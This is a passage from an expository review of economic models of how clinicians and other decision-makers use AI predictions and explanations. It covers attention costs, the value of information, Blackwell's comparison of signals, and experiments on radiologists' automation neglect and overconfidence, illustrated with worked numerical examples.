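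If fatigue acts by raising λ, the same explanation could save effort at the start of a shift and add to it by the end. With ξ = 0.75, this would happen if λ rose from 0.5 to 0.57. Total effort per case would still be lower at the end of the shift, because a tired clinician settles for less certainty.

### When reading the explanation takes effort

An obvious objection is that reading explanations takes effort too. An extension in *Beyond the Black Box* therefore introduces an explanation-reading cost, λe, for each unit of information the explanation contains:

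reading effort = λe × (average entropy after the prediction − average entropy after the explanation)

In the companion paper's maze illustration, λe is low for a highlighted route and high for a written list of about two dozen turns. In terms of cognitive load theory, λ mostly reflects intrinsic load and λe mostly reflects extraneous load, and the model adds the two efforts as the theory adds the two loads. The match is rough because complicated content can make even a well-presented explanation hard to follow.

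Reading effort can easily cancel the savings. At λ = 0.5, the explanation with ξ = 0.75 saved 0.0036 and contained 0.040 nats, so total effort rises if λe is above about 0.09. At λe = 0.2, total effort is 0.086, compared with 0.081 for the black box. At λ = 0.57, where the explanation already added effort, the total rises from 0.062 to 0.076. Proposition 10 proves that when explanations can raise effort without reading effort included, they can also raise it with reading effort included. Below the first threshold, explanations still save effort if λe is lower than λ, and the saving is (λ − λe) times the information they contain.

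The clinician can also leave the explanation unread. Proposition 8 shows that she reads it only if λe is below a threshold, and that this threshold is never higher than λ. An explanation is therefore worth reading only if its information takes less effort per unit than information from the scan. If both took the same effort, she could do at least as well with the scan alone, because there she chooses what to learn and when to stop, whereas the explanation comes as a fixed package that may contain more than she would have wanted to find out. (One line of the companion's proof leaves out a factor of λ, but the result still holds when it is restored.)

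Below the first threshold of ξ there is no surplus, so her limit for λe equals λ. Above the threshold, the limit falls as ξ rises, because more of what she would read is surplus, which is worth less to her than the effort of obtaining it. At λ = 0.5, the limit is 0.45 for ξ = 0.75, 0.42 for ξ = 0.9 and 0.34 for a perfect explanation.

By Proposition 9, her accuracy and reliance are the same as if reading were free when she reads the explanation, and the same as with the black box when she doesn't. For λ = 0.5 and λe = 0.4, she reads explanations up to a ξ of about 0.94 and ignores better ones. At that point her accuracy drops from 92.4 per cent back to 88.1 per cent.

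The result that people ignore explanations because they are too dependable seems strange. It depends on measuring the effort of reading an explanation by how much it reveals, and on assuming that the clinician takes in all of it or none. Gans's result on coarse and detailed predictions depends on the same assumptions.

Suppose instead that reading takes the same effort, say 0.02, for every explanation. At λ = 0.5, the pattern reverses. She skips explanations with a ξ below about 0.76 and reads the better ones, so weak explanations save no effort. This version fits cognitive load theory better, since a cluttered display can be demanding to read even if it reveals nothing. The finding that weak explanations always save effort therefore holds only if reading effort shrinks along with the information in the explanation.

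Real people don't always read explanations that are worth the effort, and they may skip even those that are easy to read. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and decided on real loans of $10,000 using an AI's predictions of default. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations, which could reveal that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these complemented their own information and made their decisions more accurate.

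### Explanations that take effort only when they look good

Dismissing a bad explanation may take less time than verifying a good one. In the maze, a person can easily see that a highlighted route stops short, but has to trace a complete route to be sure it is sound. The companion to *Beyond the Black Box* models this as an effort of λs per unit of information, which covers both the prediction and the explanation but applies only when the explanation looks good. The total effort rises with ξ, because good explanations then change the clinician's belief more. In this model, she ignores the machine completely when λs exceeds a threshold that is lower than λ.

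That conclusion depends on a questionable formula. It deducts the effort of processing a good explanation in every case, although at θ = 0.5 only half of all explanations look good. For ξ = 0.75 and λ = 0.5, the formula implies that she stops using the machine when λs exceeds 0.27. If we deduct the effort only when the explanation looks good, this threshold doubles to 0.54. That is higher than λ, so she would use the machine even if its output took as much effort per unit of information as the scan.

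Outside maze tasks, good explanations may not be the ones that take more effort to process. In a loan-approval task, Cau (2025) found that counterfactual explanations reduced cognitive load when the AI's prediction was correct, even though participants found them less understandable.

### Explainable machines that make more errors

Weak explanations also stop reducing effort if making a machine easier to explain makes it less accurate. Proposition 6 in *Beyond the Black Box* shows that effort then rises as soon as ξ moves above one half, whatever the value of λ. The clinician has more to find out from the scan when the prediction is less accurate, and an explanation with ξ close to one half gives almost no information to make up for it.

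In the earlier example of this trade-off, where a reliable machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time when its explanation is good, effort rises from 0.092 with the black box to 0.095 at ξ = 0.6, returns to 0.092 at about ξ = 0.7 and falls to 0.079 at ξ = 1. If a hospital replaced a black box with a slightly more explainable program, its staff could therefore end up working harder, even when they are not short of time. They would save effort only if the explanations were considerably more dependable.

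## The value of an explanation

An explanation can improve a clinician's accuracy and add to her effort at the same time, so neither measure alone shows whether it is worth having. Decision theory has a single measure, the *value of information*. It is the highest expected payoff a person can reach with a signal, minus the highest she can reach without it:

value of signal V = R(V) − R(∅)

R(V) is the expected payoff of someone who sees V, updates by Bayes' rule and always takes the best action. R(∅) is the expected payoff of someone who knows only the prior.

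In the opening example, the machine's prediction raises the clinician's accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent, so if a correct report is worth 1, the prediction is worth 0.1. If only 5 per cent of patients had the disease, the same prediction would be worth nothing, because even a positive one would raise the probability of disease to only 32 per cent, which is not enough to change her report.

### Blackwell's comparison of signals

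The value of a signal depends on the payoffs, so two people can rank the same signals differently. Suppose one machine is right 90 per cent of the time for sick and healthy patients alike, and another catches every sick patient but raises a false alarm for 20 per cent of the healthy ones. Out of 1,000 patients, 200 of them sick, the total harm (counting a false alarm as 1) is:

| | Missed diseases | False alarms | Harm if a miss counts 1 | Harm if a miss counts 9 |
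|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90 per cent of the time | 20 | 80 | 100 | 260 |
| Never misses a disease | 0 | 160 | 160 | 160 |

The machine that never misses a disease is better only if a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm.

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when everyone must agree that one signal is at least as good as another. He called one signal *more informative* than another if it is worth at least as much in every decision problem, whatever the actions and payoffs. By this standard, neither machine above is more informative than the other. Blackwell proved that one signal is more informative than another whenever someone who has the first could produce the second from it, adding random noise if necessary. Economists call the second signal a *garbling* of the first. For example, a display of risk bands is a garbling of one that shows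 exact probabilities.

### Why an ideal reasoner learns nothing

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply Blackwell's result to explanations. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The software computes the explanation from the case and the machine's prediction.
2. An ideal reasoner has the case and the prediction, and knows how often each combination of the two goes with disease.
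3. She could therefore produce the explanation herself, so reading it changes neither her probability of disease nor her action.
4. If an explanation improves a real person's decisions, it must do so through something she doesn't know or can't cheaply work out.

Software computes heatmaps, counterfactuals and most other common types of explanation from the case and the prediction. Some methods also use random numbers. LIME, for instance, makes a heatmap by randomly altering the input and measuring how the output changes. This doesn't affect the argument, because noise unrelated to the disease only makes a signal less informative. Explanations that show similar past cases are less clear-cut. The ideal reasoner learns nothing from them, since she already knows how often such cases turn out to be disease, but a junior doctor can learn a good deal.

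The assumptions about the reasoner are much stronger. She must have all the information the machine uses. If the machine also uses blood tests that she doesn't have, she can learn something about the patient from an explanation that mentions a raised value, however well she reasons. She must also know how often each possible scan goes with disease, and no radiologist knows this.

Guo and colleagues note that someone who has all of the machine's inputs and knows what they imply gains nothing from its prediction either. Hardly anyone would conclude that predictions are useless, so the argument doesn't show that explanations are useless. It suggests looking for their value where people lack some of the inputs or haven't worked out what they imply. Guo and colleagues say that offering such explanations assumes that the people who receive them are irrational, which seems too strong. Someone who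 would need an hour to extract all the information from a scan can sensibly use a heatmap and spend the time saved on other patients.

The argument also bears on a dispute about what makes explanations useful. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets the person verify the machine's answer, as a route through a maze does. Guo and colleagues disagree. A notice that the program is often wrong can lead a clinician to rely more on her own knowledge, even though it doesn't help her verify the program's answer for a particular patient.

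### Three values

If an ideal reasoner gains nothing from explanations, researchers can't judge an explanation by what it is worth to her. Guo and colleagues use her as a yardstick instead, and define three values:

| Value | Definition |
|---|---|
| Theoretic | Ideal reasoner's payoff with the full case, minus her payoff with only the prior |
| Human-complementary | Ideal reasoner's payoff with the full case, minus her payoff with only the person's decisions |
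| Behavioural | People's actual payoff with the explanation, minus their actual payoff without it |

The theoretic value measures how much a decision-maker can gain by telling one case from another. It depends only on the decision problem, so it is the same for every explanation. If it is close to zero, even a perfect explanation can't much improve the decisions of someone who already uses the prior well.

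The human-complementary value takes account of what people already learn from the case without the explanation. The researcher collects the decisions they make without it and works out how well an ideal reasoner could do using those decisions alone. For the clinician from earlier sections, with a prior of 20 per cent and λ = 0.5, the theoretic value is 0.2 if the scan, fully read, settles the diagnosis. An ideal reasoner using only her reports would be right 88.1 per cent of the time, so the human-complementary value is 0.119.

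Guo and colleagues split both values into the explanation's independent value, meaning what it conveys by itself, and what a person could get only from the rest of the case. The behavioural value comes from a randomised experiment. It can be negative, and it can exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation do worse than someone who just follows the prior. Guo and colleagues take such an excess as a sign of a badly designed task, since telling participants the prior would have helped them too.

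They recommend calculating the theoretic and human-complementary values before running an experiment, and dropping the task if either is small. But a small human-complementary value isn't always a safe reason to drop a task, because people who misuse what they know have more to gain than it indicates. Suppose a clinician misreads the form and ticks "healthy" for every patient she thinks is sick and "sick" for every patient she thinks is healthy. An ideal reasoner would learn as much from her reports as from correct ones, so the calculation credits her with knowledge that doesn't improve her decisions.

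### Estimating the values

When cases have only a few simple features, a researcher can estimate the ideal reasoner's payoff by counting how often each combination of features occurs with disease. This doesn't work for scans or texts because no two are identical, so a reasoner who looked up each scan in the data would find exactly one match and appear to be right every time. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar cases into clusters. They estimate the probability of disease in each cluster from one half of the data and test it on the other half. They choose the clustering that gives the highest payoff, provided that the results from the two halves differ by no more than a small tolerance.

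Clustering throws away detail, so the benchmark is no longer a firm upper limit on what people can achieve. Guo and colleagues say that experimenters should show participants the clustered information too. But participants in the two older experiments they reanalyse had read the original texts, so in principle those participants could have beaten the benchmark.

When people disagree about the payoffs, a researcher can repeat the calculation for every cut-off at which someone might switch from "no disease" to "disease". With two states, a signal that does at least as well at every cut-off is more informative in Blackwell's sense. Guo and colleagues also propose using the lowest value over all cut-offs from 0 to 1 as a cautious estimate. As written, this estimate is always zero, because someone whose cut-off is 0 reports disease whatever she learns. It becomes useful only if the researcher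 limits the range to plausible cut-offs.

### What the demonstrations found

One demonstration uses chest X-rays from a large hospital database, with blood tests to establish whether each patient had heart trouble. The decision is whether to do a biopsy, which earns 1 if the patient is sick and 0 if not, while doing nothing earns 0.5. The theoretic value is about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the payoff from the prior alone. Similar past cases have a higher independent value than heatmap-style explanations, but all the explanations fall well short of 0.12. The human-complementary value is also about 0.12, so the physicians' decisions by themselves were worth almost nothing to an ideal reasoner. However, Guo and colleagues generated these decisions by applying a set of rules to written radiology reports, so the figure is weak evidence about real doctors.

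In one of the reanalysed experiments, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They did this poorly without an explanation. An ideal reasoner using their decisions would gain only about 0.1 over the prior, a fifth of the theoretic value, so explanations had plenty of room to help. Heatmaps over the words raised accuracy by 0.10 (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.13), and showing similar reviews raised it by 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11).

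Heatmaps that highlighted random words also raised accuracy, by 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10). Random highlighting contains no information about the review, so much of the benefit of the real heatmaps may not have come from their content. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more closely or follow the machine more readily. The three values can't distinguish between these possibilities, because the behavioural value measures only how much payoffs changed.

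In the other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, participants judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. People do this well unaided, and all but one of the explanations added almost no information beyond what the participants' own decisions already conveyed. The effects on accuracy were therefore small, between −0.02 and 0.01. Guo and colleagues say that their method would have predicted this. That is encouraging, but they made the calculation after the results were known, and the evidence comes from only two experiments.

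In the last demonstration, the auditor is a language model that must tell whether another language model had toxic comments in its training data. The explanation lists the internal features most important for a given text, with a short description of each. An ideal reasoner gains from the first three features but almost nothing from a fourth or fifth. The auditor's accuracy rose by 0.02 with three features, 0.03 with four and 0.04 with five. If these small differences are real, the auditor benefited from features that contained almost no further information, which is possible if it had not made full use of the first three.

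### Two ways of falling short

Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of limited reasoner who can benefit from an explanation that an ideal reasoner would not need.

Forming beliefs takes effort for the *misinformed* agent. She in effect sees a garbled version of the case, like a clinician who has only glanced at the scan, and makes the best decision she can from it. An explanation helps her if the probability of disease is easier to work out from the prediction and the explanation than from the scan. She closely resembles the rationally inattentive clinician, except that she cannot choose how blurred her view of the scan is.

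The *misoptimising* agent has the right beliefs, but turning them into the best action takes effort. She chooses the better action more often than the worse one, with probabilities given by a logit formula like the one for rational inattention. Suppose that after a positive prediction she correctly believes the probability of disease is 69 per cent. The best action is to report disease every time, but under the formula she does so only about 60 per cent of the time, so she is right in 54 per cent of such cases.

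An explanation now makes clear to her that the prediction has a 69 per cent chance of being correct, which already follows from her beliefs. Guo and colleagues suppose that she then adopts the prediction with a probability of 69 per cent and otherwise chooses as before. As a result, she reports disease 88 per cent of the time and is right in 64 per cent of cases. The explanation has improved her decisions without changing her beliefs. The size of the improvement depends on this rule, which Guo and colleagues offer as an example and don't test.

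Both agents need some prior knowledge. Someone who doesn't know how scans relate to disease, or how often the machine is right, cannot tell a sensible heatmap from a silly one. For her, an explanation has to include the useful fact itself, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

### News about the machine

In *Beyond the Black Box*, an explanation gives information about whether the machine is reliable, and that information can be very valuable. This is consistent with the claim that explanations give an ideal reasoner no new information, because the clinician in the model reads the explanation before she has studied the scan. Someone who had already learned everything the scan could show would know the diagnosis and have no use for the machine, reliable or not.

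Under the model's formulas, with a prior of 65 per cent and θ = 0.5, a perfect explanation is worth 0.070 to the clinician at λ = 0.5, counting both accuracy and effort. Its value falls to 0.049 at λ = 0.25, 0.020 at λ = 0.1 and 0.002 at λ = 0.01. In the limiting case of an ideal reasoner, attention takes no effort and the explanation is worthless. When λ is low, the clinician is right nearly every time without the explanation, so almost all of its value comes from the effort it saves.

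### Weighing the effort of checking

In the cost-benefit account of Vasconcelos and colleagues, the value of an explanation also lies in what people can't easily work out themselves. But while the rationally inattentive clinician chooses how much to learn on a continuous scale, a person here chooses between relying on the machine and engaging with the task, either by doing it alone or by checking the machine's answer. She picks the strategy with the highest subjective utility, which is her own estimate, not necessarily conscious, of its benefits minus its costs. An explanation matters because it can make checking easier. The idea comes from behavioural economics and from earlier research on decision aids, which found that people use a strategy more when an aid makes it less work.

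Vasconcelos and colleagues state the account in words, but a simple numerical example illustrates it. Suppose the machine is right 80 per cent of the time, and a right answer earns 1. Working alone always gives the right answer but takes effort. Checking the machine's answer also takes effort, and someone who finds a mistake must then solve the task herself. Without an explanation, checking takes as much effort as solving the task.

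| Task and explanation | Effort alone | Effort to check | Rely | Work alone | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, clear explanation | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.90 | **0.93** |
| Hard task, clear explanation | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.50 | **0.85** |
| Hard task, laborious explanation | 0.50 | 0.15 | **0.80** | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| The same, with the reward doubled | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1.60 | 1.50 | **1.75** |

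On the easy task, people would work alone even without an explanation, so there is no overreliance for an explanation to reduce. On the hard task, people without an explanation would rely on the machine. A clear explanation leads them to check the machine's answer, but a laborious one does so only if the reward is larger. The account therefore predicts, among other things, that explanations reduce overreliance more on harder tasks, and that overreliance falls as explanations become easier to understand and as the stakes rise.

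The model also predicts that people will value an explanation more when the task is harder and when the explanation is easier to follow. In the table, a clear explanation improves the best available result by 0.03 on the easy task and by 0.05 on the hard one, while an explanation that takes a lot of effort to follow adds nothing at the normal reward.

"Subjective utility" could explain almost any behaviour after the fact, so the account needs a way to measure it. Vasconcelos and colleagues adapt a method called cognitive effort discounting. Participants choose between working with only the prediction for 100 credits and also having an explanation for fewer credits. The lower offer changes after each choice, and the amount participants are finally willing to give up is the value of the explanation to them. Unlike the behavioural value, this figure includes the effort an explanation saves.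 But the published rule for changing the offer looks faulty. Someone who accepts 50 credits is next offered 25, and if she accepts that, the offer rises to 37.5 instead of falling further. If the experimenters used the rule as printed, they could not have recorded a value above about 67 credits, even for a participant who would have given up all 100.

### Net value

Lemma A.2 in the companion to *Beyond the Black Box* shows that if reading explanations itself takes no effort, the clinician's net value never falls as ξ rises. At λ = 0.57, where her effort rises, falls and rises again, her net value keeps rising, from 0.790 with the black box to 0.808 at ξ = 0.75, 0.837 at ξ = 0.9 and 0.861 at ξ = 1.

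Like the earlier result for bare predictions, the proof relies on the net-value curve being convex. The curve is convex because its slope never falls as μ increases. The slope is −1 below the search interval, rises continuously to +1 inside it as −λ ln((1 − μ)/μ), and stays at +1 above it. A higher ξ spreads the clinician's beliefs further around the same average, so with a convex curve her average net value can't fall.

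Blackwell's comparison leads to the same conclusion more directly. A clinician whose explanations have ξ = 0.9 could reduce this to ξ = 0.75 by swapping "good" and "bad" at random in 18.75 per cent of cases. The less dependable explanation is therefore a garbling of the more dependable one, so it can't be worth more, whichever errors do the most harm.

The lemma leaves out the effort of reading an explanation, which can make it not worth opening. It also measures the value of the clinician's decisions after subtracting her effort, weighted by how much that effort matters to her. Her patients are affected only by the gross value of her decisions, which can fall while the net value rises. For example, if studying a scan were all or nothing, an explanation that made her 95 per cent sure could lead her to skip a study that would have settled the matter. The lemma also concerns an average over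 patients, and a better explanation leaves some of them worse off, such as those for whom the machine guessed correctly but the explanation led her to disregard its guess.

Both the lemma and the three values also take the payoffs as given. Readers of *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman's blog post about an early version of the paper, questioned this. One pointed out that a radiologist who is responsible for the outcome may refuse to use a black box, so explanations could be valuable because they make radiologists willing to use an accurate program. Another imagined an AI counsellor that advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation is that the department mistreats women, she might enrol in protest, a reason that a score based on regret leaves out. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases in which the decision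 problem may be wrongly specified.

Finally, the lemma assumes that the clinician knows θ and ξ. If she thinks her explanations are more reliable than they are, she will stop studying too early after good ones, and the proof then no longer rules out that a free explanation leaves her worse off.

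## Mistaken beliefs about the machine, oneself and shared information

In the attention models, the clinician knows how often the machine is right, how accurate her own reading is and whether the two are based on the same evidence. Real clinicians have to guess all three, and in the models below, those guesses can be wrong.

### Radiologists and a chest X-ray program

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026; first circulated in 2023) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays drawn from 324 patient records. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, or with a program's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The program used only the image to estimate the probability of each finding. A finding counted as present if five experienced chest specialists gave it an average probability above one half. Some radiologists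 read the same patients' X-rays with and without the program's predictions, at least two weeks apart, so the researchers could see how each radiologist's estimate for the same patient changed.

The program was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, the average gap between their probability estimates and the program's shrank by 18 per cent, but their performance did not significantly improve on average. The predictions improved performance when the program was confident that a finding was absent, but worsened it when the program was unsure.

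To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues use a formula that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980:

ln(final odds) = b × ln(likelihood ratio of the machine's output) + d × ln(odds from her own reading)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a given machine output occurs with the disease than without it. Bayes' rule sets both b, the weight on the machine's output, and d, the weight on the radiologist's own reading, to 1. The best-fitting values were 0.26 and 0.88, so the radiologists gave the machine far too little weight relative to themselves, which the paper calls automation neglect. Suppose a clinician's own reading puts the probability of disease at 30 per cent, and a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time, with errors unrelated to hers, indicates disease. Under Bayes' rule, her estimate should rise to 79 per cent. With the estimated weights it rises only to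 46 per cent, so she reports no disease.

Automation neglect alone cannot explain the harm, because someone who adjusts an estimate too little in the right direction still does at least as well as someone who doesn't adjust it. The radiologists also seem to have ignored the overlap between the program's evidence and their own. Suppose that 10 per cent of patients have a finding, and the program puts the probability for this patient at 30 per cent. Taken alone, that is evidence for the finding. But the clinician has already noticed a shadow, and the program usually gives 60 per cent for films with such a shadow, so an output of 30 per cent should lower her estimate. If she had put the probability at 50 per cent and ignores the overlap, she raises it to 59 per cent, even when she gives the program's evidence a weight b of only 0.26.

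In 22.5 per cent of assessments, taking the radiologist's own reading into account reversed the direction in which the program's output pointed. In those cases, the predictions moved radiologists 0.042 further from the standard on the probability scale, whereas a Bayesian would have moved 0.085 closer. Of the models Agarwal and colleagues compared, only the one that included both mistakes reproduced the harm from uncertain predictions.

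Automation neglect can make explanations much less effective. In the earlier example with a prior of 65 per cent and θ and λ both 0.5, a clinician accepts a positive prediction without study once a good explanation has a ξ above 0.60. If she gives the machine's evidence a weight of 0.26 and her own belief full weight, ξ must exceed 0.99. Most explanations would then not lead her to accept a prediction without study, however well she understood them.

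It is less clear whether the neglect persists after long use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a study of software for detecting blood clots in the lungs, reports that disagreement between radiologists and the software fell sharply after a hospital deployed it. The radiologists may have learned what the software was good at, or they may have begun to defer to its results.

### Counting the same evidence twice

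Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out what ignoring the overlap does as machines improve. The person estimates a number, such as the size of a tumour. She and the machine each average some clues from a common pool, and s is the share of the machine's clues that she already has. (The paper calls this share λ.) She knows how precise each source is but treats them as independent. Her average squared error is then

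1/T + 2sτ_A/T²

where T is the sum of three precisions: the prior's, hers and the machine's, τ_A. Precision is one divided by the variance. The second term is zero if nothing overlaps.

With s = 0.6 and the prior and the person both at a precision of 1, the average squared errors are:

| Machine's precision | Person alone | Machine alone | Together, ignoring overlap | Together, by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
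| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.480 | 0.459 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

A weak machine makes her slightly worse, a middling one makes the pair better than either alone, and a strong one would do better without her. If less than half of the machine's clues overlap with hers, it always helps her. In this example, the pair can never beat the better of the two when the overlap is above 0.75. Amin and colleagues conclude that a good enough machine always outperforms the person it assists, but this assumes that she never learns how much they share. In the last column, she still adds something.

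The same mistake distorts the decision to study. Suppose a clinician with a prior of 20 per cent for disease glances at the scan and sees a shadow that is nine times as likely in sick patients as in healthy ones, which raises her estimate to 69 per cent. The program then predicts disease because of the same shadow. This gives her no new information, but if she treats the prediction as a second sign of equal strength, her estimate rises to 95 per cent. At λ = 0.5 she stops studying at 88.1 per cent, so she reports disease at once when she should have kept looking.

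A heatmap could make this worse or better. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a heatmap on a plausible shadow is a good explanation and raises her trust. Here it is also a hint that the program has no information beyond what she has seen, which helps if she recognizes this. Amin and colleagues suggest designing systems to separate the machine's new information from what the user already knows, and training machines to predict what people miss.

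If the effort of attention were the only cause of her mistakes, they should not depend on s once she knows what the prediction adds. A researcher could test this by giving two groups equally informative advice, one with new evidence and one with evidence they already have, and checking whether the second group gains as much confidence as the first.

### One weight for every case

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Management Science*, study people who have information the machine lacks. They hypothesize that a person takes a weighted average of her own estimate and the machine's, using the same weights every time, whether or not her private information matters in that case. They call this naive advice weighting.

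Suppose a clinician always averages her own estimate of a patient's risk with the machine's. One patient tells her something that isn't in the records. She correctly estimates his risk at 80 per cent and the machine estimates 20, so her average of 50 is 30 points too low. She knows nothing extra about the next patient. She estimates 50 per cent and the machine correctly estimates 20, so her average of 35 is 15 points too high. She gives the machine's estimate too much weight in the first case and too little in the second, and no fixed weight would be right for both.

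An explanation that lists the information the machine used should help her, because she can check whether the list includes what the patient told her. An explanation that only raised her general trust in the machine would improve the second estimate but worsen the first. Rational inattention predicts that her weight varies with the value of her own information, and that the difference grows with the stakes. Under naive weighting, her weight stays fixed.

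People may also treat advice as something other than evidence. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) had 377 people estimate from photographs the probability that someone was over 21. Participants then saw an AI recommendation ("more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21") and could revise their estimate. About half of them learned how accurate the AI was. In both groups, people revised their estimates most when the AI contradicted a confident belief, less when they were unsure, and hardly at all when it confirmed a confident belief.

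Grether's formula gives nearly the opposite shape. One alternative that fitted better, called inertial updating, has people look for the nearest belief compatible with the recommendation and go part of the way there. For a recommendation of "over 21" that a Bayesian thinks is right three times in four, the two rules give:

| Belief before (per cent) | After, by Bayes' rule | After, going halfway to 50 |
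|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 30 |
| 40 | 67 | 45 |
| 80 | 92 | 80 |

Small financial rewards for revising do not seem to explain why people leave their beliefs unchanged. The payment rule penalised squared errors, so by Bayes' rule revising from 40 per cent pays about three times as much as revising from 10 per cent, yet people on average revised more at the extreme. Only 47 per cent of individuals passed the test for a point beyond which they stopped updating, so inertial updating describes the average better than individuals.

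If people read a recommendation this way, an explanation that makes the machine seem more reliable won't increase the confidence of someone who already agrees with the recommendation. She would remain less sure than she should be, and might keep studying a case that the advice had settled.

### Overrating one's own reading

A clinician can also be wrong about her own accuracy. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have a disease or not, the clinician is right 80 per cent of the time and the machine 90 per cent, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the machine is right 69 per cent of the time, so she should defer to it, which would make her right 90 per cent of the time. If she believes that she is right 95 per cent of the time, she overrules the machine in every disagreement and remains right only 80 per cent of the time. Better information about the machine's average accuracy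 won't help, because she could know that figure exactly and still believe that she is more accurate.

A dependable explanation would help her a lot. With θ = 0.8 and ξ = 0.9, a good explanation raises the probability that the prediction is correct to 98.6 per cent, which is higher than even her inflated estimate of her own accuracy. She therefore follows the prediction when the explanation is good, relies on her own reading otherwise, and is right 93.8 per cent of the time. A colleague who knows her own limits reaches the same accuracy, but starts from 90 per cent. On these numbers, explanations help overconfident people most, provided that they read the explanations correctly.

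Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2025), who devised the age-guessing task, found that people with low ability gained most from an AI if they knew their ability was low. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, repeated the analysis on the 227 radiologists. Among radiologists whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well, those whose unaided accuracy was one standard deviation higher gained 0.69 percentage points less from the AI, a large difference given that the average gain was 0.52 points. Agarwal and colleagues cite Martin's finding that radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more. However, the radiologists were not randomly assigned to be well or poorly calibrated, and those who judge themselves well may differ in other ways. A cleaner test would compare radiologists given feedback on their past accuracy with others given a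 larger bonus, since only the feedback would correct a wrong belief.

### Stakes, time and calibration

It is tempting to conclude that if accuracy rises with the stakes, the problem was attention. The clinician who counted the shadow twice shows why this is too quick. Doubling the stakes, or halving λ, makes her study a case she would otherwise have closed:

| Accuracy in cases with a shadow and a positive prediction | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.25 |
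|---|---|---|
| Counts the shadow once | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| Counts the shadow twice | 0.692 | 0.886 |

More attention makes her much more accurate but doesn't correct her belief, and the mistake shows up in her confidence. With the stakes doubled, she is 98 per cent sure whenever she reports disease, but only 86 per cent of those patients have it. The patients of a rationally inattentive clinician with correct beliefs are sick as often as she expects at every λ, even when she is unsure. An experimenter should therefore vary the stakes and also ask people how sure they are.

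Agarwal and colleagues randomised a bonus for accuracy and found no significant difference in the results. This fits a wrong belief only slightly better than scarce attention, because a single $120 bonus covered dozens of cases, so extra care over one film changed a radiologist's expected pay very little.

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) prove in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that free advice never lowers the average payoff of a person's final action if there are only two states and she interprets the advice correctly. This holds for any payoffs and any posterior-separable attention cost, so objections to entropy-based costs don't affect it. If advice lowers average payoffs in a two-state task, at least one of the other assumptions must have failed, and the assumption of correct beliefs is an obvious candidate.

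The radiologists got worse only after certain predictions, not on average, and rational inattention allows for that. Suppose λ = 0.5, the prior is 20 per cent and a prediction lowers the probability of disease to 15 per cent. The clinician then examines the case less carefully and is right 88.1 per cent of the time. Without the prediction, she would have been right about the same patients 90.7 per cent of the time, assuming that her errors are unrelated to the machine's. After a prediction that raises the probability to 35 per cent, she is again right 88.1 per cent of the time, compared with 80.3 per cent without it.

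So a model in which attention takes effort predicts harm after mildly reassuring advice, when people look less carefully. But the radiologists did worse after uncertain predictions of between 20 and 60 per cent, which on average raised their estimates. They also spent about 4 per cent longer on each patient when they had the program. Unequal harms could explain extra false alarms, as in the earlier example with a nine-to-one ratio, but not why the reported probabilities got worse. Together, these findings are fairly good evidence of mistaken beliefs. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers could observe what each radiologist took from the film, because their estimates of b and d assume that she would have read it the same way with or without the program.

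### When neglecting advice is sensible

Defenders of rational inattention can argue that many apparent biases save effort. For example, a clinician would have to compare hundreds of past cases to learn how much her evidence overlaps with the machine's, and a rule of thumb may serve her well enough. A similar argument applies to advice that takes a lot of work to read, as in Gans's result on detailed predictions.

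The reply is plausible when someone gains less from advice than she could. It fails when she does worse with the advice than without it, because ignoring advice takes no effort. In the first row of the table for Amin and colleagues' model, the person would make a smaller error if she never looked at the machine's estimate. She uses it only because she wrongly thinks it helps. The reply also does not easily explain why the radiologists spent extra time on the predictions when doing so brought no average improvement.

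With three or more states, advice can make decisions worse without any mistake. Chen and colleagues consider a treatment worth +1 to mildly ill patients (30 per cent of the total), −3 to patients who shouldn't have it (60 per cent) and +3 to severely ill patients (10 per cent). Not treating is worth 0. Take λ = 1. Without advice, the clinician studies every patient, mainly to find the severe cases, and also catches many mild ones. Her decisions are worth 0.36 per patient. Now suppose a program correctly rules out severe illness in six patients out of seven. Studying those patients further is no longer worth the effort, so she treats none of them and misses all the mild cases among them. The value of her decisions falls to 0.28, which a researcher who saw only the decisions might well attribute to bias, but her net value rises from 0.12 to 0.22 because she works so much less.

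Explanations can also make a perfectly rational person follow a machine less. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) models a doctor who sees no disease and learns that the machine disagrees. The machine has either detected something she missed or interpreted the same features differently. Suppose she missed something in 40 per cent of disagreements, and the probability of disease is 90 per cent in those cases and 40 per cent in the rest. Without an explanation, the probability of disease is 60 per cent, so she always follows the machine and is right 60 per cent of the time. With an explanation, she knows which case applies, follows the machine only when she missed something, and is right 72 per cent of the time. An experimenter who recorded only how often she changed her mind would wrongly conclude that the explanation had made her too reluctant to follow the machine.

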